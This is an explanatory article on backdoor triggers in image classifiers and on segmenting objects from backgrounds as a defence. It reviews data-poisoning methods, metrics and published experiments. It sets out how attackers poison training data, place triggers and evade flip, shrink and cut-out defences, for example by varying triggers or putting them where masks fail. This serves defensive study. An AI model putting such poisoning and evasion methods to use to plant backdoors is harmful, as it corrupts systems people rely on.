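# Separating foreground from background as a defence against backdoor triggers in images

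## Backdoors, triggers, and the division of an image into object and background

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the classifier give an answer an attacker chose in advance whenever a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the picture. On all other pictures the classifier behaves normally. The trigger may be on the object the classifier is supposed to identify or in the background. If it is in the background, a natural defence is to remove the background and show the classifier only the object. Whether this works depends a good deal on who or what decides which pixels belong to the object.

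### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose a farm camera has a classifier that distinguishes ten kinds of animal, including dogs and wolves. An attacker wants it to label a wolf as a dog whenever there is a small sticker on the fence behind the wolf. The attacker takes some training photographs of sheep, cows and wolves, adds the sticker to the fence in each, and changes the label to "dog". These are poisoned images, which are training images that someone has altered or relabelled so that the model learns the backdoor.

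Training adjusts the model's weights to fit the labels of the clean and poisoned images as closely as possible. In the clean images, the label matches the animal. In the poisoned images, the label contradicts the animal, but the images share the sticker. The model therefore learns to classify by the animal when the sticker is absent and by the sticker when it is present. Later, it classifies a wolf in front of a bare fence as "wolf" and the same wolf in front of the stickered fence as "dog".

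The pasting step has a simple form, which Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, set out pixel by pixel. Let x be the original photograph, v the trigger pattern, and m a map that is 1 on the pixels where the sticker goes and 0 elsewhere. The poisoned image is then

x̃ = m·v + (1 − m)·x

The poisoning ratio, the share of training images that are poisoned, can be very small. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on a face recognition system in which the trigger was a pair of black-framed glasses. It worked more than 90% of the time with roughly one poisoned image in 10,000.

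Relabelling can expose the attack, since anyone who looks through the training set may notice a sheep labelled "dog". A clean-label attack avoids this risk by poisoning only pictures of the target class and leaving their labels correct. In the farm example, the attacker would use pictures of dogs in front of stickered fences, and the model would learn to treat the sticker as evidence of a dog.

The sticker is a patch trigger, a small pattern pasted onto the image. A natural trigger is an ordinary object or scene feature, such as a ball or a striped wall, that serves the same purpose. Some triggers have no specific location. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks that warp the whole picture very slightly. Cutting away the fence would do little against those, because the warp bends the animal too.

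*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first demonstration of this kind of poisoning. Gu and colleagues trained a detector of American traffic signs on images in which they had pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and relabelled the signs as speed limits. The backdoored model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the network that fired only when the trigger was present.

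In that experiment the trigger was the note on the stop sign, so a clean cut around the sign would have kept it. In a simpler experiment in the same paper, with handwritten digits, the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner of the image, where there is never any ink, so a clean cut around the digit would have removed it. Gu and colleagues did not test any separation of object from background.

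### Two numbers, and why one is not enough

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from outside the target class that the model assigns to it. If 1,000 photographs of animals other than dogs have the sticker on the fence and the model labels 950 of them "dog", the ASR is 95%. Abbasi and colleagues write the ASR as a probability over the whole test set, including the target class. With ten equally common animals, a flawless model with no backdoor would then score 10% because it would correctly label the dogs.

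Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly. The attacker wants to keep it high because a buyer who tests the model on ordinary photographs will reject one that performs badly. In the traffic sign experiment, average clean accuracy was 90.0% for the model without a backdoor and 89.3% for the one with the yellow-square backdoor. A gap of 0.7 percentage points is too small for a buyer to notice, so testing on clean images alone cannot reveal a backdoor.

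A defence should be judged on both its attack success rate (ASR) and its clean accuracy. Suppose the farm replaces every photograph with a grey rectangle. The classifier then gives the same answer each time, so the ASR is zero as long as that answer isn't "dog", but clean accuracy is only 10%. Guo and colleagues therefore require any removal step to bring the ASR close to zero while leaving accuracy roughly unchanged.

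Published work often doesn't report both ASR and clean accuracy. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 65% of the defences from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences came with an ASR, but only 48% and 39% came with a clean accuracy. *SoK* also reran a representative set of defences. On ImageNet-1K, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only Metasift brought the average ASR to 1% or below while keeping clean accuracy at roughly 66 to 80%. The others either left the backdoor working or drove accuracy towards zero. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, a smaller benchmark, Metasift suppressed the backdoor but reduced accuracy to single digits, which the ASR alone would not have shown.

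### The object cut-out

The foreground is the set of pixels that belong to the object the classifier is supposed to name. The background is everything else, including other objects: the fence, the sticker, a bucket, a second animal that happens to be passing. A mask, M, records the division, with 1 for each pixel to keep and 0 for each pixel to remove. The object cut-out is then

x′ = M·x + (1 − M)·r

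where r is whatever fills the space that the background leaves. This is the attacker's pasting formula turned to another use. Both operations overwrite part of a picture through a mask.

When the poisoned image x̃ is put into the second formula, the trigger v is multiplied by M·m. If the mask is 0 wherever the sticker is, that product is 0 everywhere, and the result is exactly the cut-out of the same photograph without the sticker. The classifier receives identical pixels in both cases, so it cannot react to the sticker, however thoroughly it learned the backdoor. The ASR falls to the rate at which the model mistakes cut-out animals without stickers for dogs, which may not be zero because the list includes wolves.

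That conclusion comes from algebra, not an experiment, and it depends on three conditions that can fail. The mask must exclude the sticker. The sticker must not change the mask in any other way, such as by making the mask-maker miss the animal. Finally, r must contain nothing derived from the sticker.

The simplest choice for r is a constant colour such as black or grey. Another is the background from a different photograph. A third is inpainting, which fills the removed region with plausible content made from its surroundings or by a generative model. Inpainting works well for small regions. A defender who suspects only the sticker can set M to 0 there and 1 everywhere else, then fill the gap with more fence. If the defender removes the whole background, a generative model has to generate a whole new scene.

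Each of these lowers accuracy, because classifiers rely partly on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found that models lost about 12 to 16 percentage points when objects stood on plain black, white or noise backgrounds. The filling itself can also mislead the model. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ordinary photographs and found that the predictions of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of its predictions had little to do with the content. One continuous black surround probably has a milder effect, because it looks less like a crossword than scattered squares do, but the model may still respond to the black as a pattern.

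Jain and colleagues also removed pixels in a way that needs no r. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of small tiles, so they withheld the tiles covering the unwanted region. The transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same, or changed to a related one, even when large parts of the image were missing.

### Where the mask comes from

We have so far assumed that the mask is given. A defender actually has to obtain it, and the main sources differ in a way that matters for security.

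One source is a segmentation model, which divides an image into regions, each given by a mask. The best-known general tool is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Mintun, Ravi and colleagues built at Meta and trained on over a billion masks (*Segment Anything*, 2023). A user gives it a prompt, such as a click or a box, and it returns a mask for whatever is there. Prompted with a grid of 32 by 32 points, it produces about 100 masks for an average image. For the farm photograph, these might include the wolf, its ear, the fence, a single plank and the sticker.

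SAM does not indicate which of its masks shows the animal. The annotators who helped make its training data did not name the things they outlined, and *Vision and Language Reference Prompt into SAM for Few-shot Segmentation* (2025) lists the lack of class labels as a limit on SAM's practical use. A click on a shirt may refer to the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM offers up to three masks, typically for a whole, a part and a smaller part, and a person or another program has to choose among them.

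SAM 3, a later version (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025), makes the choice easier because it accepts a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object in the picture. The farm could ask for "animal" but not sensibly for "wolf", since the classifier's job is to determine whether the animal is a wolf. The wording of the request also affects which objects stay in the image. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of errors in the image-and-text model CLIP, used a related tool, GroundedSAM, and added "foreground objects" after the class name so that the foreground mask would include distracting items such as a bucket. That wording suited a study of errors, but it would be a poor choice for a defence because the mask could also include an object that an attacker had placed beside the animal.

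Another source is a detector of the main object, which needs no prompt and returns a single foreground mask. One established form is salient object detection, which *SegDis* (Luo, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes as locating what attracts human visual attention, usually because it differs from its surroundings in colour, brightness or texture. Such a detector may miss a wolf in dry grass or pick out a bright sticker. Its performance also depends on its training data. Luo and colleagues trained a model only on camouflaged objects, many of them animals, and then ran it on ordinary pictures of conspicuous objects. It came close to a purpose-built detector on animals but fell behind it on other objects.

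The remaining source is a saliency map. The term can mislead, because the map shows how much each part of an image contributes to a particular model's prediction, regardless of what would draw a person's eye. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a version computed from the classifier's own gradients, which measure how strongly the score for a class would respond to a small change in each pixel. Later methods such as Grad-CAM use the network's inner layers. The map's values are graded, and keeping only the pixels above some threshold turns it into a mask. The 2013 paper already used such maps as the starting point for segmenting objects.

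SAM and a main-object detector do not use the suspect classifier, so a backdoor in it cannot affect their masks, although they are trained models too and could have faults or backdoors of their own. A saliency map computed from the classifier can be affected. On a clean photograph of a wolf, it may well highlight the wolf. When a sticker on the photograph causes the classifier to output "dog", an accurate saliency map should highlight the sticker. A defender who keeps only the highlighted region would then keep the trigger and discard the wolf. For the same reason, the map can help a defender find the trigger and remove it.

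### Training images, test images, or both

A defender can separate foreground from background in the training images, in the images the model receives once it is in use, or in both. Which of these is possible depends mostly on how the defender obtained the model.

Someone who downloads a finished model, or pays an outside firm to train it, has only the test images to work on. Guo and colleagues call a defence that works on these images a data-level defence. It requires the incoming picture, a source of masks, and the ability to feed the classifier an altered version of the picture. If the mask comes from SAM, the classifier can stay a black box, meaning that its owner sees only inputs and outputs. A gradient-based saliency map requires access to the inside of the model. Speed also matters because the defence runs on every image. Carion and colleagues report 30 milliseconds per image for SAM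 3 on a high-end graphics processor. The backdoor remains in the weights, so a bad mask on any new photograph could let the sticker reach the classifier.

A defender who trains the model on images collected from elsewhere can act earlier, by removing the background from the training images. This requires access to the training set and control of the training run, but no knowledge of the trigger. If the masks are good, they remove the sticker before the model can learn from it. In an attack that changes labels, some cut-out wolves and sheep will still be marked "dog", which is ordinary label noise and may reduce accuracy somewhat. Saliency maps are awkward to use at this stage because the defender must first train a classifier on the poisoned data to produce them.

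The masks would have to be very accurate, though. Suppose that 10% of the training images carry the sticker and the segmentation fails to remove it from one in a hundred of those. One training image in 1,000 then still has a working trigger, ten times the proportion that was enough in the attack with the glasses. The comparison is loose, because a sticker on a fence may be harder to learn than a pair of glasses on a face, but a low failure rate clearly doesn't guarantee safety.

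Treating only the training images or only the test images also creates a mismatch, because the model is then tested on backgrounds, either flat or natural, that were absent from its training data. Applying the same cut-out at both stages avoids this, and there is some evidence that it helps. When Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed at random, its predictions changed far less often as patches were removed at test time. Retraining cannot, however, restore any information the background provided about the animal. The defender also needs the training data, control of the training run, and a segmentation step in front of the classifier for as long as it is in use.

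## Removing or replacing the background: the ImageNet-9 experiments and object cut-outs

An object cut-out is useful only if the classifier can still recognise the object without its surroundings. The best evidence on this comes from experiments on classifiers that have no backdoor. These experiments also show how much the background influences a classifier before an attacker adds anything to it.

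### ImageNet-9 and its variants

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. Each photograph has exactly one bounding box, a rectangle marking the object's location. For variants that needed the object's shape, they used GrabCut, an older segmentation algorithm.

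Xiao and colleagues then made seven altered versions of the dataset. One shows the object cut out on plain black. Three paste the object onto the background of another photograph, taken from the same class, a random class, or the next class in the list. The remaining three keep the background and remove the object by blacking out its exact shape, blacking out its whole bounding box, or covering the box with a repeated strip of the surrounding scenery. They avoided inpainting models here because such a model might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

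They also checked the segmented test images by hand and removed those where the segmentation had missed the object or kept a lot of background. An automatic defence would not have this manual check, so the accuracies below are for better masks than it would get from GrabCut alone.

The table gives the percentage of test images that each of four ResNet-50 models classified correctly. The models differ only in their training images, and the "larger set" has about four times as many. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

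| Test images | Trained on whole photographs | Trained on whole photographs, larger set | Trained on random backgrounds | Trained on cut-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 86.0 | 96.3 | 73.2 | 54.6 |
| Object on black (cut-out) | 63.2 | 84.1 | 74.9 | 84.2 |
| Object on background of its own class | 73.8 | 89.9 | 71.3 | 47.6 |
| Object on background of a random class | 53.6 | 75.6 | 71.5 | 35.9 |
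| Object on background of the next class | 48.8 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 33.0 |
| Background only, outline blacked out | 42.2 | 55.8 | 26.7 | 27.9 |
| Background only, box blacked out | 32.9 | 34.0 | 15.3 | 23.6 |
| Background only, box covered with scenery | 40.5 | 43.6 | 14.6 | 22.6 |

A model trained on whole photographs loses nearly 23 percentage points of accuracy when the background turns black, and 12 points even with the larger training set. Some of that loss comes from the cutting and pasting itself. Accuracy falls from 86.0% to 73.8% even when the object moves to a different background from its own class, which is still a clue to the right answer. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured reliance on backgrounds by the gap in accuracy between same-class and random-class backgrounds, since both versions have the same rough edges around the object. The gap was 13 to 22 points for the architectures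 they trained on the larger set, and 6 to 14 points for models trained on all of ImageNet.

Backgrounds alone were also fairly informative, since models trained only on them classified 40 to 50% of images correctly. Xiao and colleagues estimated that, for about 35% of images, a model trained on whole photographs needs the background to classify the image correctly.

The last column is the most encouraging one for a defender. A model trained and tested on cut-outs reaches 84.2%, less than two points below the 86.0% of the model trained and tested on whole photographs. Most of the 23-point loss seems to come from testing a model on a kind of picture it never saw in training, and only a little from the missing background. This probably isn't limited to broad classes such as "dog" and "fish", because models that Xiao and colleagues trained on 144 narrow classes relied on backgrounds slightly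 less, with a gap 2.3 points smaller than for nine broad ones.

### Misleading backgrounds, and training on random ones

Backgrounds chosen to mislead a model can do more harm than random ones. Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would make a model output the background's class instead of the object's, and found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 output "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects.

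They call that share an attack success rate, but nobody had poisoned these models, so it does not measure the success of a backdoor. The 87.5% figure is also high partly because the attacker can try many backgrounds on each object and needs only one to fool the model. The model with the larger training set was still right about three quarters of the time on randomly chosen backgrounds. Even so, an attacker who can replace the whole scene may not need a backdoor. A defender who fills the space around a cut-out with a random photograph could also pick one of these misleading backgrounds by accident.

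The third model in the table was trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. It scored between 71 and 75% on every test set that contained the right object, regardless of the background. When the object's bounding box was hidden, it scored about 15%, barely better than guessing. Its saliency maps also highlighted more of the object. However, this training lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 13 points.

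This kind of training might also prevent a model from learning a background trigger, although Xiao and colleagues did not test that. Suppose the farm from the earlier example cuts out every animal in its poisoned training set and pastes it onto the background of another randomly chosen image. The stickered fences end up behind animals with all ten labels, so the sticker stops predicting "dog". The sticker still appears with the label "dog" in images where the mask kept it along with the animal, and a few of those may be enough to teach the backdoor.

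Mask quality may therefore matter more for security than for accuracy. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) describes removing, randomising and swapping backgrounds in self-supervised training, where a model learns from images without labels. These methods still worked when the masks contained substantial noise. That finding is useful for making a model rely less on backgrounds, but it doesn't carry over to backdoors.

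### Attacks that change only background pixels

Xiao and colleagues replaced entire backgrounds. Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) had already shown, in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, that subtler changes to the background could be enough to mislead a classifier. They used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges each pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error, up to a fixed limit per pixel. They set this limit to zero for the object's pixels so that only the background changed.

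On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 99.19% to 0.08%. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 95.17% to 59.26%. Rothberg and colleagues also attacked Inception v3, a larger classifier for ImageNet photographs, using a second network to draw a box around the object. Before the attack, Inception v3 classified eight of nine pictures correctly. Afterwards, the right class was not among its top ten predictions for any of them, and its average confidence in the right class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. The effect was large, though nine pictures are too few to estimate accuracy and the boxes were imperfect.

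Unlike a backdoor attacker, who can reuse the same sticker, this attacker computes a new pattern for every picture and needs access to the model's gradients. In both attacks, the classifier responds to pixels outside the object, which an accurate cut-out would remove.

Rothberg and colleagues proposed a different remedy, localised adversarial training, which generates these attacks throughout training and teaches the model to label the attacked images correctly. They altered everything outside the middle of each image without locating the objects, so "background" here means the border of the picture.

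Rothberg and colleagues report the results as cross-entropy loss, which rises as the model puts less probability on the right class, and give no accuracies for the retrained models. Localised training reduced loss under the background attack from 61.80 to 0.23 on MNIST and from 2.96 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. It also reduced loss on unaltered images, by 4.35% and 1.63% respectively, whereas adversarial training normally makes a model worse on ordinary images. When they let the attack alter every pixel during training, loss on unaltered images rose by 39.9% on MNIST and 88.9% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, however, localised training gave little protection against an attack on the whole image, reducing the loss only from 54.00 to 45.37.

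So a model can learn to ignore part of the picture with little or no loss of accuracy, at least with small images and centred objects. It is doubtful that this would work against a backdoor, because the training protects against small changes to each pixel, while a sticker can be as bright as the attacker likes. The false labels in a poisoned training set would also reward the model for using the sticker.

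### Segmenting first, with newer models

Both segmentation and classification have improved a great deal since these experiments. The best model that Xiao and colleagues tested classified 78.0% of images with random backgrounds correctly. A large version of CLIP, the image-and-text model, gets 91.9% on the same kind of images without masking. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that figure as part of a study of how much masks would add.

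OCCAM is in effect the object cut-out with a crop added, and it needs no training. A segmentation model first produces a mask for each object in the picture and for the background. For each mask, OCCAM replaces everything outside it with grey, crops the picture to a square around what is left, and enlarges the crop to the original size. It then picks the region that seems to be the main object and classifies it.

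Rubinstein and colleagues picked the region in two ways. The automatic method measures how uncertain five CLIP models are about each region, on the assumption that they will be most certain about a real object. The other method picks the region that gives the true label the highest probability. It can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true label, but it let the researchers test how good the masks were. The table shows CLIP's accuracy in percent, which for Waterbirds and UrbanCars is the accuracy on the worst-performing group of images.

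| Dataset | No mask | Region picked automatically | Region picked with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| Waterbirds (land and sea birds on land or water) | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars (cars with misleading scenery and objects) | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-D (generated objects in odd places) | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

The masks are very good. Using the accurate reference masks that come with Waterbirds gave 96.7%, hardly more than the 96.0% in the table. Picking the right mask is the hard part, and on ImageNet-9 the automatic choice made CLIP perform worse than using no mask. The gains in the last column, including the perfect score on UrbanCars, therefore overstate what a defender could expect.

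Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, which receives the mask as an extra input and leaves the background in the picture. Even when they used the true label to pick the region, AlphaCLIP reached only 89.1% on Waterbirds, so the background still had some influence. This would be a serious weakness against a backdoor, because the classifier would still receive the sticker's pixels.

Three of these four datasets consist of objects that researchers cut out and pasted elsewhere, which may exaggerate how much backgrounds matter. Rubinstein and colleagues also used natural photographs of the same kinds of animal in typical and unusual places, such as polar bears on snow and on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points worse on the photographs taken in unusual places. Greying out the background only reduced the gap to 8.5 points, which suggests that many of those photographs were harder for reasons other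 than the background.

### The cut-out as a backdoor defence

No published experiment appears to report the ASR of a backdoored classifier after a plain object cut-out, with the trigger in the background. TRIM, a similar defence from *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), also multiplies the picture by masks from SAM, but it does so for every region in turn and compares the regions' features to look for a trigger. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that ConFoc, an older related defence, assumes that the trigger doesn't overlap the object. The cut-out has the same limitation. Beyond this, one has to reason from how cut-outs affect clean classifiers.

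If the farm wants to cut out each animal before classifying it, it first has to choose the right region. Classifying every region separately and keeping the one that the classifier is surest about works poorly even without an attacker. When Rubinstein and colleagues tried this with a single CLIP model on Waterbirds, accuracy was 78.6%, below the 83.6% without masks. A backdoored classifier would probably do far worse, because the sticker alone on a grey background may well produce "dog" with near certainty. A saliency map computed from the suspect classifier has the same problem.

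A group of separately trained models should avoid this, as long as they don't share the backdoor. Otherwise the choice has to come from a main-object detector or a prompted segmentation model. However, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) shows that attackers can also put backdoors in segmentation models.

The farm then has to decide how closely to cut. A tight mask may cut off an ear or a tail. Leaving a margin reduces that risk but keeps a strip of background, and a sticker anywhere in that strip survives. If the animal fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, a margin of 10 pixels on every side increases the area kept by 44%. A bounding box often keeps even more background. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, cite a review of chest X-ray classifiers which found that models restricted to a rectangle around the lungs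 still relied heavily on areas outside the lungs.

In the ImageNet-9 tests, filling the background with plain black gave higher accuracy than using a random photograph, by about 10 points for the model with the smaller training set and 9 for the other. This makes sense, since a random photograph usually contains cues for the wrong class. A background from the animal's own class would work better, but choosing one requires knowing what the animal is. Xiao and colleagues also tried blurring the original background, and accuracy fell between the results for black and for same-class backgrounds. However, a blurred sticker might still activate the backdoor. The colour of a flat fill also matters with some triggers.

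A mismatch remains when a model trained without cut-outs is used on them. In the ImageNet-9 tests, such a model lost 12 points with the larger training set, which is in line with what Bersch and colleagues found. Retraining on cut-outs recovers most of this loss, but the model then depends on the segmentation step.

Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*, measured how removing backgrounds from training images affects accuracy. They used PASCAL VOC, a dataset of 20 classes with a segmentation map for each image, to train four ResNet-18 models, and tested them all on ordinary photographs. The model trained on ordinary photographs scored 94.81%, compared with 83.55% for the one trained on cut-outs with a black fill and 78.95% for the one trained on cut-outs with random noise. A model trained on half cut-outs and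 half whole photographs scored 88.84%. Mixed training therefore recovers some of the lost accuracy, but if the training set were poisoned, any triggers in the whole photographs would remain.

The loss can be much larger. Bassi and colleagues trained a classifier on segmented lungs and then removed the segmentation step. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.645 to 0.217.

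### The nearest thing to a direct test

Another experiment by Bassi and colleagues more closely resembles a background trigger. They added a triangle, circle or square to the background of their training images, depending on the label. For three breeds of dog, they used a triangle for pugs, a circle for Tibetan mastiffs and a square for Pekingese. They then tested each model on images with the matching shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that matched the wrong breed.

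A standard classifier got 192 of 201 dogs right when the shapes matched, 89 when there were no shapes and only 10 when they were misleading, because it had learned the shapes and very little about dogs. A second system, which erased the background with a segmentation model before classifying, had an F1 score of about 0.52 in all three conditions. The pattern was the same in two other tasks, where the second system scored about 0.62 on chest X-rays and 0.79 on facial attributes regardless of the shapes.

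The segment-first system was modestly less accurate than classifiers trained on whole images without added shapes, scoring 0.519 against 0.556 on the dogs and 0.794 against 0.802 on the faces. On the X-rays it did better, with 0.619 against 0.546. The X-rays had misleading background features of their own, and the test images came from hospitals that were not in the training set.

This is good evidence that cutting out the object in both training and testing can neutralise a strong background cue, but it is weaker evidence about backdoors. The segment-first classifier was trained on cut-outs, so it presumably never learned the shapes, and the experiment doesn't show how a classifier that already has a backdoor would respond to cut-outs. The shapes also agreed with the correct labels in training, whereas a backdoor attacker poisons a small share of the images and often gives them false labels.

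The study mainly tested the ISNet, which uses a saliency map instead of a segmentation step. Training penalises any contribution to the prediction from outside a supplied mask, and the trained ISNet needs neither masks nor maps. The shapes affected it as little as they affected the segment-first system, and it was more accurate on the X-rays, with an F1 score of 0.775.

Other ways of directing a model's attention worked much less well. A network trained to segment and classify together fell from 0.522 with matching shapes to 0.380 with misleading ones on the dogs. One that used Grad-CAM maps for a similar purpose fell from 0.935 to 0.100. Evidently, a model that can locate the object may still use the rest of the picture to classify it.

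It is unclear how poisoned labels would affect the ISNet. If a photograph of a sheep with a sticker is labelled "dog", only the sticker explains the label. The penalty would train the model to ignore the sticker, while the false label would train it to rely on the sticker.

### How much of the attack gets through

The effect of imperfect masks on a model that already has a backdoor is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of triggered images in which the mask keeps the trigger, a the ASR on those images, and b the rate at which the model outputs the target class when the trigger is gone. The ASR after the cut-out is then

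ASR = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Take a hypothetical case in which the farm's mask drops the sticker in 92% of images and keeps it in 8%. The ASR is 98% with the sticker and 3% without. The 3% is not far-fetched. If a ten-class model misclassifies 16% of cut-outs and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class gets 1.8%, and wolves will look like dogs more often than that. The result is

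0.08 × 0.98 + 0.92 × 0.03 = 0.0784 + 0.0276 = 0.106

or 10.6%. The few images with a leaked sticker contribute 7.8 points of this, almost three quarters of the total. Halving the leak from 8% to 4% would bring the ASR down to 6.8%, while halving the model's ordinary confusion from 3% to 1.5% would bring it down only to 9.2%. To get the ASR below 5%, the mask would have to keep the sticker in no more than about 2% of images. No mask could get it below 3%.

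The cut-out lowers the attack's success rate from 98% to 10.6%, but it also affects every clean image. Suppose the farm's camera takes 10,000 photographs, 10 of which show the sticker, and clean accuracy falls by 12 points, as it did for the ImageNet-9 model with the larger training set. The cut-out then prevents about nine successful attacks and causes about 1,200 extra ordinary errors, so it is worthwhile only if a successful attack is at least 140 times as harmful as an ordinary error. That may well be true for a wolf among the sheep, but probably not for a photo album. If retraining reduced the accuracy loss to two points, the threshold would drop to about 23 times.

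The calculation also assumes that the 8% of mask failures are random. Masks tend to fail for specific reasons, such as the sticker touching the animal's outline or sitting on something the animal is holding. An attacker who knows this can put the sticker there every time, which brings q close to 1 and the ASR back close to 98%.

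## Where the trigger lies: moved patches, nearby objects and scenery

An object cut-out can only remove a trigger that is in the background, and the attacker decides where the trigger goes. It therefore matters whether attackers have good reason to put it in the background, either because models learn background triggers easily or because defenders find them hard to remove. Experiments with patches give only indirect evidence on this, because they record a patch's position in the picture and not whether it is on the object. Experiments with ordinary objects and scenery give more direct evidence, but they don't test a cut-out either.

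### Moving a patch after training

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested whether a backdoor still works if the trigger moves. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on the 32 by 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. They poisoned a quarter of the training images with a 3 by 3 pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner. The ASR was 100% when the square was in the same corner at test time, but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, while brightening them made no difference.

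The order of the training steps may explain part of this sensitivity. Networks for CIFAR-10 usually train on randomly shifted crops, so that they learn to recognise an object wherever it is. Li and colleagues shifted the photographs before pasting on the square, so the square was always in the same place during training. An attacker who only supplies poisoned images can't control this order. The victim's random crops would shift the square along with the rest of the image, and the model would probably learn to recognise it over a wider area.

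### Flips and shrinking as a defence

The result suggested a defence: slightly altering every incoming picture so that the trigger is no longer where it was in training. Li and colleagues tried flipping the picture left to right. They also tried shrinking it by a few pixels and padding it back to its original size, placing the smaller picture at random within a black border. Both methods take little computation, and neither requires clean data, access to the model's weights, or any knowledge of the trigger.

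The table gives the ASR in percent for VGG-19. The faint patch is a square pasted at 20% opacity, and the clean-label attack uses a different, symmetrical pattern. In the last three rows, the attacker randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images before training.

| Attack | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| Faint patch | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
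| Clean-label pattern | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Patch, varied in training | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Faint patch, varied in training | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Clean-label pattern, varied in training | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |

Shrinking by four pixels works well against the fixed triggers, and flipping works unless the pattern is symmetrical. Both also reduce clean accuracy much less than a cut-out does. Across the two networks, flipping lowered it by less than one percentage point, and shrinking by four pixels lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3 points. But the last three rows show that an attacker can defeat both defences with very little effort.

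Varying the trigger in training also matters when triggered images are photographed with a real camera. Li and colleagues printed some triggered images and photographed them from different distances. In every picture they show, the varied patch worked and the fixed patch failed. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper with the same measurements, concludes that fixed patches are far less effective with real cameras. The Post-it note on the stop sign, described earlier, did work in a real photograph, presumably because signs appear at many places and sizes in road pictures, so the model learned the note as part of a sign rather than as a mark at a fixed point in the frame.

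On the farm, flipping the images might defeat the attack if the camera is bolted to a post and also took the poisoned images, because the sticker on the fence would then appear at the same point in every picture. If the training photographs came from many cameras, the sticker's position would already vary, and flipping would probably achieve nothing.

Flipping and shrinking move the object and the background together, so they don't separate the two. Cut-out methods that include a crop, such as OCCAM, may also disrupt the trigger in a similar way. When the mask lets part of the trigger through, cropping to the object and enlarging the result moves and resizes that part, which would lower the ASR on those images. An attacker who varied the trigger in training would cancel most of this benefit.

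### Corners, the middle, and size

Li and colleagues moved the trigger after training, whereas a 2023 study by Abad and colleagues varied its position during training and apparently kept it in the same position for testing. They used four networks pretrained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and retrained only some of the layers. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The trigger was a black, white or green square in one of the corners or the middle of the picture, with sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the picture's. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. They ran each combination five times and also tested some other attacks, training 11,120 backdoored models in total.

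The trigger's position had opposite effects on different datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the object is usually in the middle, triggers smaller than 8% worked less well in the middle than in the corners. At 8%, position made no noticeable difference. On TinyImageNet, triggers worked much better in the middle than in the corners, where the ASR was mostly around 0% and reached 40% at best, with a large green square. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre. They conclude that no position is best for the attacker in general.

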